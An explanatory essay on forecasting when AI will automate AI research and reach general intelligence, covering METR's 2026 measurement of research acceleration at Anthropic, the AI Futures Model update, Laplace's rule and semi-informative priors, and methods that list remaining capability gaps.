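The model has a series of milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) exists when the leading AI company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also have research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Taste matters because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, and researchers with better taste learn more from each one. The last milestone before superintelligence is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive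 tasks.

AI coders let the company run more experiments with its computing power, and AI with good taste makes those experiments more informative. The results improve the company's algorithms, which raises effective compute and produces AI with better coding skills and taste. Cotra's 2020 model had no such feedback loop because it assumed algorithms would improve on a schedule.

A common formula from the economics of innovation shows when the loop accelerates. In simplified form,

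$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=a\,L^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}.$$

Here $S$ is the efficiency of AI software, the left side is its growth rate, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $a$ is a constant. $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the labour that the same chips can supply, so $L$ is proportional to $S$ and the growth rate is proportional to $S^{\lambda-\beta}$.

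If $\lambda-\beta=0.1$, each doubling of efficiency takes 93% as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating even without new chips. If the difference is $-0.1$, each doubling takes 107% as long, and progress gradually slows. Researchers can't yet measure $\lambda$ and $\beta$ precisely enough to know which case is closer to the truth.

The date for the Automated Coder mostly depends on simpler numbers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and, impressed by Opus 4.6, had lowered the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one. With a starting horizon of one hour and a constant doubling time, these changes alone cut the wait from 69 months to 44. The model's median moved less because the model includes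 many other factors, but two judgments by one person can shift the result by more than a year.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this problem, calling it a huge weakness that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It adds two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which it prefers, on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the update estimates how fast uplift minus 1 is doubling and extends that trend until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

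### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence of how strong the feedback loop was. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, these included test scores for three systems better than any the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

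METR, quoted by Zvi, concludes that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the truth were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi notes that without the scores of unreleased systems, the data could still fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate.

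METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows that such causes can matter. By April it had already found faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer.

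The 80% figure is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

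In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double the figure for an earlier model a few months before. There is some reason to doubt such reports, because in METR's experiment with open-source programmers in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer, although the programmers thought it had made them faster. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI saved 18% of the time for programmers from the original group and 4% for new recruits. Neither saving was clearly different from zero, and METR thinks the true benefit may have been larger because some of the people and tasks that gained most stayed out of the experiment.

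Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar number to the staff's by a different route. Effective compute grows through bigger training runs, at a rate $g_c$, and through better algorithms, at a rate $g_s$. If AI doubles the overall rate but training runs keep growing as before, algorithms have to improve $m$ times as fast, where

$$g_c+m\,g_s=2(g_c+g_s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=2+\frac{g_c}{g_s}.$$

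Cotra puts $m$ at about 2.5 to 3, or 2 to 3 after allowing for doubt about METR's estimate. Better algorithms need experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows only as before, labour has to increase by a factor of $m^2$, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the required factor is now about 10.

This makes the staff's answers more believable but doesn't confirm them, because the calculation relies on METR's estimate and on an assumption about how much experiments matter. If labour were twice as important as experiments, an $m$ of 2.5 would require only about four times as much labour instead of six.

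METR and Anthropic have also disagreed about how much progress had already accelerated by the summer. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a threshold is reached when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached this threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the mid-July models already had.

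### The November 2026 update

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into a speedup they could compare with their AI Futures Model, which they had last run in August. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI has sped up progress by a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7. In that run, even Kokotajlo's distribution, which had the most aggressive assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. On this measure reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, had put measured progress up to July at only about 75% of the scenario's pace.

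Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated runs that showed a speed-up of about 1.7 in November. The median date at which those runs reached SAR was February 2027. The team also tried several simpler methods, most of which leave out any further speed-up from automation.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
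| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the extra research speed gained per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

In most of the runs that passed the filter, AI has much better research taste today than it does in the other runs. In the typical run that passed, AI already matched the median human researcher's taste in September 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than the rise in most of the runs that had passed the November test.

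Filtering is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the model is basically right and the forecasters only chose the wrong numbers. But a result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is also a reason to doubt the model itself. If its structure is wrong, for example because it misrepresents how AI's coding ability speeds up research, the runs that match November may still predict 2027 poorly. The authors looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion.

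The filter also treats 1.7 as exact, but METR's range is 1.3 to 3, and applying the same 80% to that range gives 1.2 to 2.4. The low end would have surprised few people. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi.

The simpler methods make 2027 look less like an artifact of one model. But nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic or on what its staff say about themselves, so I would give their agreement less weight than if they were five independent forecasts.

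The overall forecast of SAR in 2027 can be checked soon, unlike Cotra's median of 2050. If Anthropic and its competitors still depend on their human researchers at the end of 2027, all but one of the methods in the table will have given dates that were too early.

### Could the feedback stall?

Some readers thought the update went too far. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people have begun to treat superintelligence that year as the default. When growth is accelerating, small errors in the rate of acceleration produce large errors in the date.

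Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, regards METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). The report shows that a moderate improvement in AI can produce a great deal of extra research labour, but it is less informative about how much progress that labour can produce without more computing power for experiments.

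Some economists have argued that a shortage of computing power would cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. METR's findings are strong evidence against the most extreme version of that view, since progress roughly doubled while computing power grew no faster than before. Davidson thinks the shortage could still begin to slow progress later, when labour is even more plentiful. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers would need bigger clusters of chips to discover them. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times while investigating. Davidson concludes that the question is still open. Even without an accelerating loop, automating all AI research would probably make progress two to three times as fast.

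METR's estimate of a doubling covers only well-specified tasks, and Naam's data from OpenAI suggest that progress on messier real work has been slower. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic mainly by assisting its researchers and makes few important contributions fully autonomously. A researcher who works ten times as fast with AI still chooses what to work on, and a SAR would have to make those choices at least as well. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role, but the public evidence doesn't show how quickly AI's judgment about experiments is improving.

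## Base rates from comparable goals

All the forecasts so far depend on someone's knowledge of AI or on measurements of it. A forecaster can instead ask how long similar goals took. This is called the outside view, or reference class forecasting, while reasoning from the details of the case is called the inside view. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team designing an academic curriculum. The team can estimate how long the work will take from its own members and plans, or from how long earlier teams took. The earlier teams are the reference class, and their record supplies the base rate.

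The outside view helps correct people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But nobody has built human-level AI, so no earlier case matches it closely. Forecasters have instead used AI's record of failure and the records of other ambitious goals.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His method for answering this works equally well for something that has failed every time.

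Suppose that each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and that at the start every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. A run of $n$ failures has probability $(1-p)^n$, so it makes small values of $p$ more credible than large ones. The chance of success in the next trial is the average of $p$, weighted by how well each value explains the failures:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp}=\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

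Each further failure lowers the chance a little more. The chance that the next $t$ trials all fail is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}\times\dots\times\frac{n+t}{n+t+1}=\frac{n+1}{n+t+1},$$

so the chance of success within $t$ trials is $t/(n+t+1)$.

Most accounts date AI research from a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, so the field has gone 70 years without reaching human-level AI. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year and 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten. The chance reaches 50% 71 years from now.

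The answer depends on when the count begins. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, considered several other dates. Computing power comparable to the brain's first became available for a billion dollars around 2000, and someone who thinks earlier attempts were hopeless could count only the 26 years since then. That raises the ten-year chance to 27%. Philosophers started trying to represent rational thought with symbols around 1650, and counting from then lowers the chance to 2.6%. One could also start in 5000 BC, since people have always tried to automate their work. Technology advanced very slowly in ancient times, so Davidson counted the seven thousand years before 1956 as 139 to 220 modern years. The ten-year chance is then 3% to 5%.

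The forecast can also depend on the length of a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. The chance of another decade without one is 2/3 if a trial lasts a decade, but only 11/21 if it lasts a year. Laplace's rule gives the first trial even odds however short it is, so choosing shorter trials amounts to assuming that earthquakes are more frequent. Sevilla and Erdil recommend shortening the trials until the answer stops changing much. After $T$ years without an event, the chance of another $t$ years without one is then $1/(1+t/T)$. The length of a trial now makes little difference for AI, because the record is already 70 years long. The chance of success within ten years is 11% if the trials are decades and 12.5% if they are infinitely short.

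Whether trials are counted in calendar time or in research effort matters much more. Looking ahead from 2020, Davidson found that Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if each calendar year counted as a trial, but 71% if each year of one researcher's work did. The higher figure implies that researchers would do nearly two and a half times as much work in those 16 years as in the previous 64.

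Both figures are probably too high. In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and 91% within ten, but ambitious projects rarely succeed that quickly. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, Davidson argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of anything unprecedented because it starts at even odds.

### Choosing a more realistic starting point

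Davidson's 2021 report, written for Open Philanthropy, replaces the even odds on the first trial with a probability taken from comparable goals. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability held before looking at the evidence in question. This one uses a little information about ambitious goals but none about how AI works. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

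If the first-trial probability is $1/N$, the chance of success in the next trial after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}.$$

The number $v$ controls how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. Laplace's rule is the case where $N=2$ and $v=1$. With $N=100$, fifty failures lower the yearly chance from 1/100 to 1/150 if $v=1$, but to 1/600 if $v=0.1$, a drop that Davidson considers a large overreaction. With $v=1$, the value the report mostly uses, there is an even chance of success within the first $N-1$ trials.

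To choose $N$, Davidson looked at four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance of success | How informative |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
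| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The estimates for ambitious technologies draw on 11 successes that took a median of 75 years. The limit of 1/130 assumes that history contains two developments as important as AGI. The limit of 1/100 is a check on the whole method, because if every technology now in progress had a higher chance, we would expect an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade. Davidson thought all these arguments fairly weak and settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

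With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 failures up to 2020 lowered the yearly chance only to 1/364. Someone who expected AGI to take about three centuries shouldn't be very surprised that it didn't arrive in the first 64 years. The start date also matters much less. Counting from 1956 gives a 2.6% chance in the next ten years, and counting from 2000 gives 3.0%.

### Counting effort instead of years

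A calendar year is a poor measure of effort in a field that is growing quickly. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other kinds of trial: a 1% increase in all the work AI researchers had ever done, and a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. These are the chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020:

| What the trials measure | Low | Central | High |
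|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The figures for researchers' work are higher because AI was growing faster than most fields. Davidson assumed that research effort ordinarily grows 4.3% a year and that effort in AI grows 11% a year. At those rates, one year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years of trials, so the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40.

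Computing power was growing even faster, because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more on them. Davidson estimated from progress in image recognition that about five doublings of computing power were equivalent to one doubling of research. The growth expected by 2036 was therefore equivalent to about 37 ordinary years if the largest training run cost $100 million by then, and 69 if it cost $100 billion. Combining these possibilities gave a central estimate of about 10%.

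The rest of the increase, from 10% to 15%, came mostly from a later start date. An AI that matches the brain may need at least as much computing power as the brain, and its developers would have to run it for a couple of weeks to find its faults. Nobody had used that much computing power on an AI system until shortly before 2020. If AGI was impossible before then, almost none of the earlier failures count against it. Davidson gave this later start date half the weight in the estimate based on computing power.

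The overall estimate gave 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Assuming that AGI had not arrived by 2025 lowered the 2036 estimate from 8% to 4.6%.

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the report, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one whose chance of success is informative about all later trials. Davidson accepts that the trials are unrealistic, since AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. But in models where researchers must complete several steps in order, the yearly chance of AGI after about 50 years was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

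This reply works only if nobody knows how many steps are left. If three independent breakthroughs were still missing in 2020, and Laplace's rule applied to each, the chance of having all three by 2036 would be $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, instead of 20%.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

The data on mathematical conjectures are the best of the four sets, although Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. In 2014, AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, if it had been settled, when. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes the analysis, which used a Kaplan–Meier estimate. For each age, this method calculates what share of the conjectures still open at that age were then settled. It can include unsolved conjectures because each one counts for as long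 as it has been open.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely. This implies a constant hazard rate of about 0.6% (1/170) a year. The chance that somebody settles a given conjecture within ten years is therefore about 6%, however long it has been open.

The half-life describes the conjectures people remember, so it is too long for conjectures in general. A conjecture proved within a month rarely gets a Wikipedia article, while one that remains unproved for a century becomes famous for it. Bergal also mentions a bias in the opposite direction, since people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it.

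The bias towards stubborn problems matters less in a forecast of AGI, which is also famous partly because decades of work have not achieved it. The list of 11 successful technologies is more seriously biased because it leaves out every field that failed. Davidson tried to allow for this with the cautious estimate of 1/300.

A forecaster can avoid both biases by choosing the conjectures first and then waiting to see which are solved. Sempere's *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* does this with 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022, counting each year since a conjecture was proposed as one failed trial. Laplace's rule predicts, with 90% confidence, that mathematicians will solve 6 to 16 of them within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten. A half-life of 117 years predicts only about 4, 6 and 12, roughly a third as many.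 The experiment should help show which base rate is closer, but one new technique can settle several conjectures at once, so the evidence will be weaker than 206 independent cases would provide.

### Which goals are comparable?

The main objection to base rates is that the answer depends largely on the choice of reference class. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that forecasters have to decide which events are similar before they can count them, and have no clear way to judge this. *The Outside View isn't magic* uses the term "reference class tennis" for the resulting arguments over whether a particular example belongs in the class.

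AGI could be placed in many reference classes. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested hard business problems, ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and inventions that took a long time to get from idea to working machine, such as the computer. Even within a single class, the estimate depends heavily on judgment. For ambitious technologies, Davidson's figures range from a lower limit of 1/3000 to an optimistic 1/50, which correspond to a 0.5% and a 12% chance of AGI by 2036.

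Broad classes also group very different goals together. A reader of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, the forum post announcing the report, noted that the same prior should apply to longevity escape velocity, mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. These seem unlikely to be equally hard.

In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommends comparing statistics from more than one reference class. If the statistics agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think harder.

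Davidson also averages the classes, then adjusts their weights according to how well each predicted the failures so far. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100. The chance of 64 years without AGI was 12% under 1/10 and 61% under 1/100, so by 2020 the weights should have moved to 17% and 83%. This lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 13% to 10%.

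Averaging therefore greatly reduces the weight of very optimistic classes, but it changes the weights little when the classes disagree more moderately. If the forecaster had instead started with equal weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, the weights would have moved only to 39% and 61%. The result still depends heavily on the initial choice of classes and weights.

### When to set the base rate aside

When an event has repeated enough times, the choice of prior has little effect on the forecast. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have no more earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above before 2030. With data from only the last three such earthquakes, their method gave 38% and Laplace's rule gave 24%. With the last 14, they gave 44% and 40%. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so forecasters need a different kind of evidence.

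Davidson says the prior isn't useful when much better evidence is available. For example, forecasters don't need a base rate for the next iPhone's release once Apple has announced the date. They can also do better than the prior if they can measure how far away a goal is and how quickly it is getting closer, or if the goal would have obvious precursors, as a large settlement on Mars would.

For AGI, even imprecise evidence can matter more than the prior. A forecaster who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives AGI a 0.9% chance of arriving in the next ten years, and one who starts with 1/100 gives it 5.6%. Suppose recent progress then convinces both that AGI is at most 40 years away, but gives them no information about when in that period it will come. Their ten-year chances become 26% and 29%, which nearly removes their sixfold disagreement. They still need to determine whether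 the evidence justifies the 40-year limit, and they can't do that from base rates, which leave out everything AI has learned to do since 1956.

An old base rate can also become useless when the rate of effort changes. In 2016 Muehlhauser quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began. A yearly rate based on the earlier decades would not have reflected this increase. The opposite mistake is to count years in which hardly anyone was trying. In the discussion under Sempere's experiment, one reader doubts that mathematicians tried to square the circle in every year between antiquity and 1882.

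Counting effort instead of years helps only if the forecaster can predict the effort. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the computing power used in the largest training run would grow about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. Epoch AI estimates that it had already grown about 1,700-fold by 2025.

The same effort can also start to achieve more. The 117-year half-life comes from a time when people did nearly all the work of proving theorems. In 2026, AI has solved famous open problems and, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), over half of the problems in a test called First Proof, so that half-life is now probably far too long. If mathematicians and AI together solve more than 24 of Sempere's 206 conjectures by November 2027, the result will be little evidence of how well Laplace's rule worked before AI could do mathematics.

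## Reasoning from the problems still unsolved

Base rates leave out what AI can already do. A forecaster can use that information by listing what present systems still can't do, estimating how long each gap will take to close, and combining the estimates into a date. Engineers plan projects in much the same way, but they usually know how to do each item on the list.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose that five unsolved problems stand between present AI and the goal, that different teams work on all five at once, and that each problem takes 10 years on average to solve. Suppose also that the solution times are independent and exponentially distributed, so each problem has a constant hazard rate, as the mathematical conjectures in the previous section roughly did.

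The goal arrives when the last problem falls, which takes much longer than 10 years on average. With five problems open, the first solution comes after an average of two years (10/5). The next takes another 2.5 years (10/4), and the waits keep growing as fewer problems remain:

$$\frac{10}{5}+\frac{10}{4}+\frac{10}{3}+\frac{10}{2}+\frac{10}{1}\approx 23\text{ years}.$$

If researchers have to solve the five problems one after another, the average time to finish is 50 years, but it is 10 if a single discovery would solve them all. The forecaster may also have overlooked some problems, so the last column shows the effect of adding three more of the same kind.

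| How the problems are related | Five problems | Eight problems |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery solves them all | 10 years | 10 years |
| Separate, tackled in parallel | 23 years | 27 years |
| Separate, tackled in sequence | 50 years | 80 years |

If the problems are worked on in parallel, the three overlooked problems add only about four years to the average time, but they cut the chance of an early arrival by a larger proportion. The chance of solving every problem within 10 years is $(1-e^{-1})^5$, or 10%, with five problems and 2.5% with eight.

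Even when the list of problems is complete, the estimate for each one is also hard to get right. Muehlhauser's 2013 review for MIRI describes how, in the early 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that all of them would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that $\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$ is transcendental (not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). The proofs came in the reverse order. Mathematicians proved that $\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$ is transcendental within a few years and proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

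### Asking how far a field has come

One version of the method replaces the list with a single question about how much of the distance to the goal researchers have already covered. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson guessed that the parts of AI that use probability had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years. Hanson then put the question to about 15 other experts, most of whom had spent at least twenty years in their fields. They had to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, to avoid counting only the areas that had done well.

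Most answers were low. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% of the distance for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. If a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years and continues at that pace, it needs another 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

AI researchers answered the same question very differently in the 2016 round of ESPAI, a large survey. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers and finds a median wait, counted from 2020, of 372 years for Hanson's experts and 36 years for the ESPAI researchers. Experience explains part of the gap. Answers from ESPAI respondents with less than ten years in their field implied a wait of 24 years, while answers from those with at least twenty years implied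 142, though only eight respondents had that much experience.

Researchers also gave answers that conflicted with these slow estimates when asked directly for a date. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace 2015) points out that surveys put human-level AI 30 or 40 years away, while specialists reported covering only 5–10% of the remaining distance in twenty years. Both answers could be right if progress accelerates. If a field has come 5% of the way in twenty years and its pace doubles every ten, the other 95% takes about 39 years instead of the 380 it would take at a constant pace. Hanson's experts mostly saw no acceleration, but two-thirds of the ESPAI respondents did, and the computing power behind their work was growing exponentially.

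Straight-line extrapolation failed badly for language processing. Cardie's 20% implied that human-level ability would take another 80 years, until around 2093. Twelve years after that answer, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) described AI systems as broadly matching or exceeding most well-educated people at reading and writing. Hanson's respondents had probably described the past accurately, and the mistake was to assume that the next decade would resemble it.

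### Scoring ten abilities

A more detailed list needs a way to divide up human ability. In 2013, Muehlhauser doubted that anyone had a good one or knew how much each ability should count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it adapts the tests that psychologists give people. Each domain is worth ten points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

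| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two scores, although companies had released much better systems by then.

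Three domains (storing memories, retrieving them, and speed) didn't improve at all between the two systems. They account for 23 of the 43 missing points, and progress in the other seven domains is weak evidence of when they will improve. So extrapolating from the total is unreliable. It rose 30 points in the 29 months between the systems, and would pass 95 around September 2028 only if that rate continued.

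The total can also hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets excellence in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. An AI with full marks in nine domains and no ability to form lasting memories would score 90% but perform poorly in most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues don't present the score as a forecast of automation. It leaves out physical skill and the specialised knowledge needed for particular jobs, so an AI could reach 100% and still be far from HLMI, which covers every task.

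Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott used it to forecast when AI would meet it. They sorted the missing abilities by the kind of advance each would need: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models of 2024, or a paradigm shift like the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Most gaps seemed to need only engineering because scores were already rising. For example, on part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%.

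The exception was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. AI systems could imitate it by keeping earlier material in their context window, but this didn't work over weeks or months. Khoja and Hiscott expected a standard breakthrough to be enough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a system scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. If the other gaps need only engineering already under way, those dates depend mainly on continual learning, which Khoja and Hiscott call the most uncertain item on their list.

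### Adding gaps to a benchmark

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025), by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It used the time-horizon model that titotal criticised. It also used a method called "benchmarks and gaps", which combined a trend with a list of gaps.

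They started from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that a computer can score. An S-shaped curve fitted to the best results suggested that AI would roughly match the best human engineers on these tasks in 2026. They then listed the ways a real engineer's job is harder than the benchmark and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, AI would need to overcome each difference. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

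| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
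| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are rough, since the estimates have long late tails and their medians don't add up exactly. Lifland's 80% range for the first gap alone ran from 2 to 144 months. In a simulation that also allowed for AI speeding up research, the median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* roughly accepts the forecast for RE-Bench, so most of the four-year difference from Lifland came from the gap list.

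Lifland and Jurkovic added the gaps in sequence, which could easily count the same progress twice. They tried to prevent this by making each milestone strictly harder than the last and estimating only the extra time it would need. Managing several projects added so little time because an AI that could already handle month-long tasks and huge codebases would have most of the necessary skills. This is a sensible way to treat overlapping problems, but it's difficult to guess how much of a skill an AI will still have to learn after acquiring several others that no AI has yet.

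Even with the row for overlooked problems, Lifland thought the model's forecast was too early, and his overall forecast was 2030. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 update, he thought 2030 had proved the better estimate. He again added time for unknown problems, but less than before because the newer model had been tested more thoroughly. The earlier forecast itself contained at least one overlooked problem, a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the goal was reached. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 that the bug had moved the median by about nine months.

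### What happened to the older gaps

For decades, critics listed common sense among AI's unsolved problems. Hendrycks and colleagues give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for it, on questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. The models picked up this knowledge from enormous amounts of text while learning to predict the next word, and nobody had to program it in. But AI systems showed much weaker common sense about video. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best systems of 2025 did only slightly better than chance on Meta's IntPhys 2, which tests whether they can tell if the events in a clip are physically plausible.

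Novel puzzles remained unsolved for longer. In the ARC-AGI tests, a solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids, so memorised answers don't help. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*). GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% (*OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*), GPT-5.5 reached 85% (*OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*), and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% (Zvi, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Much of this progress came from reasoning models.

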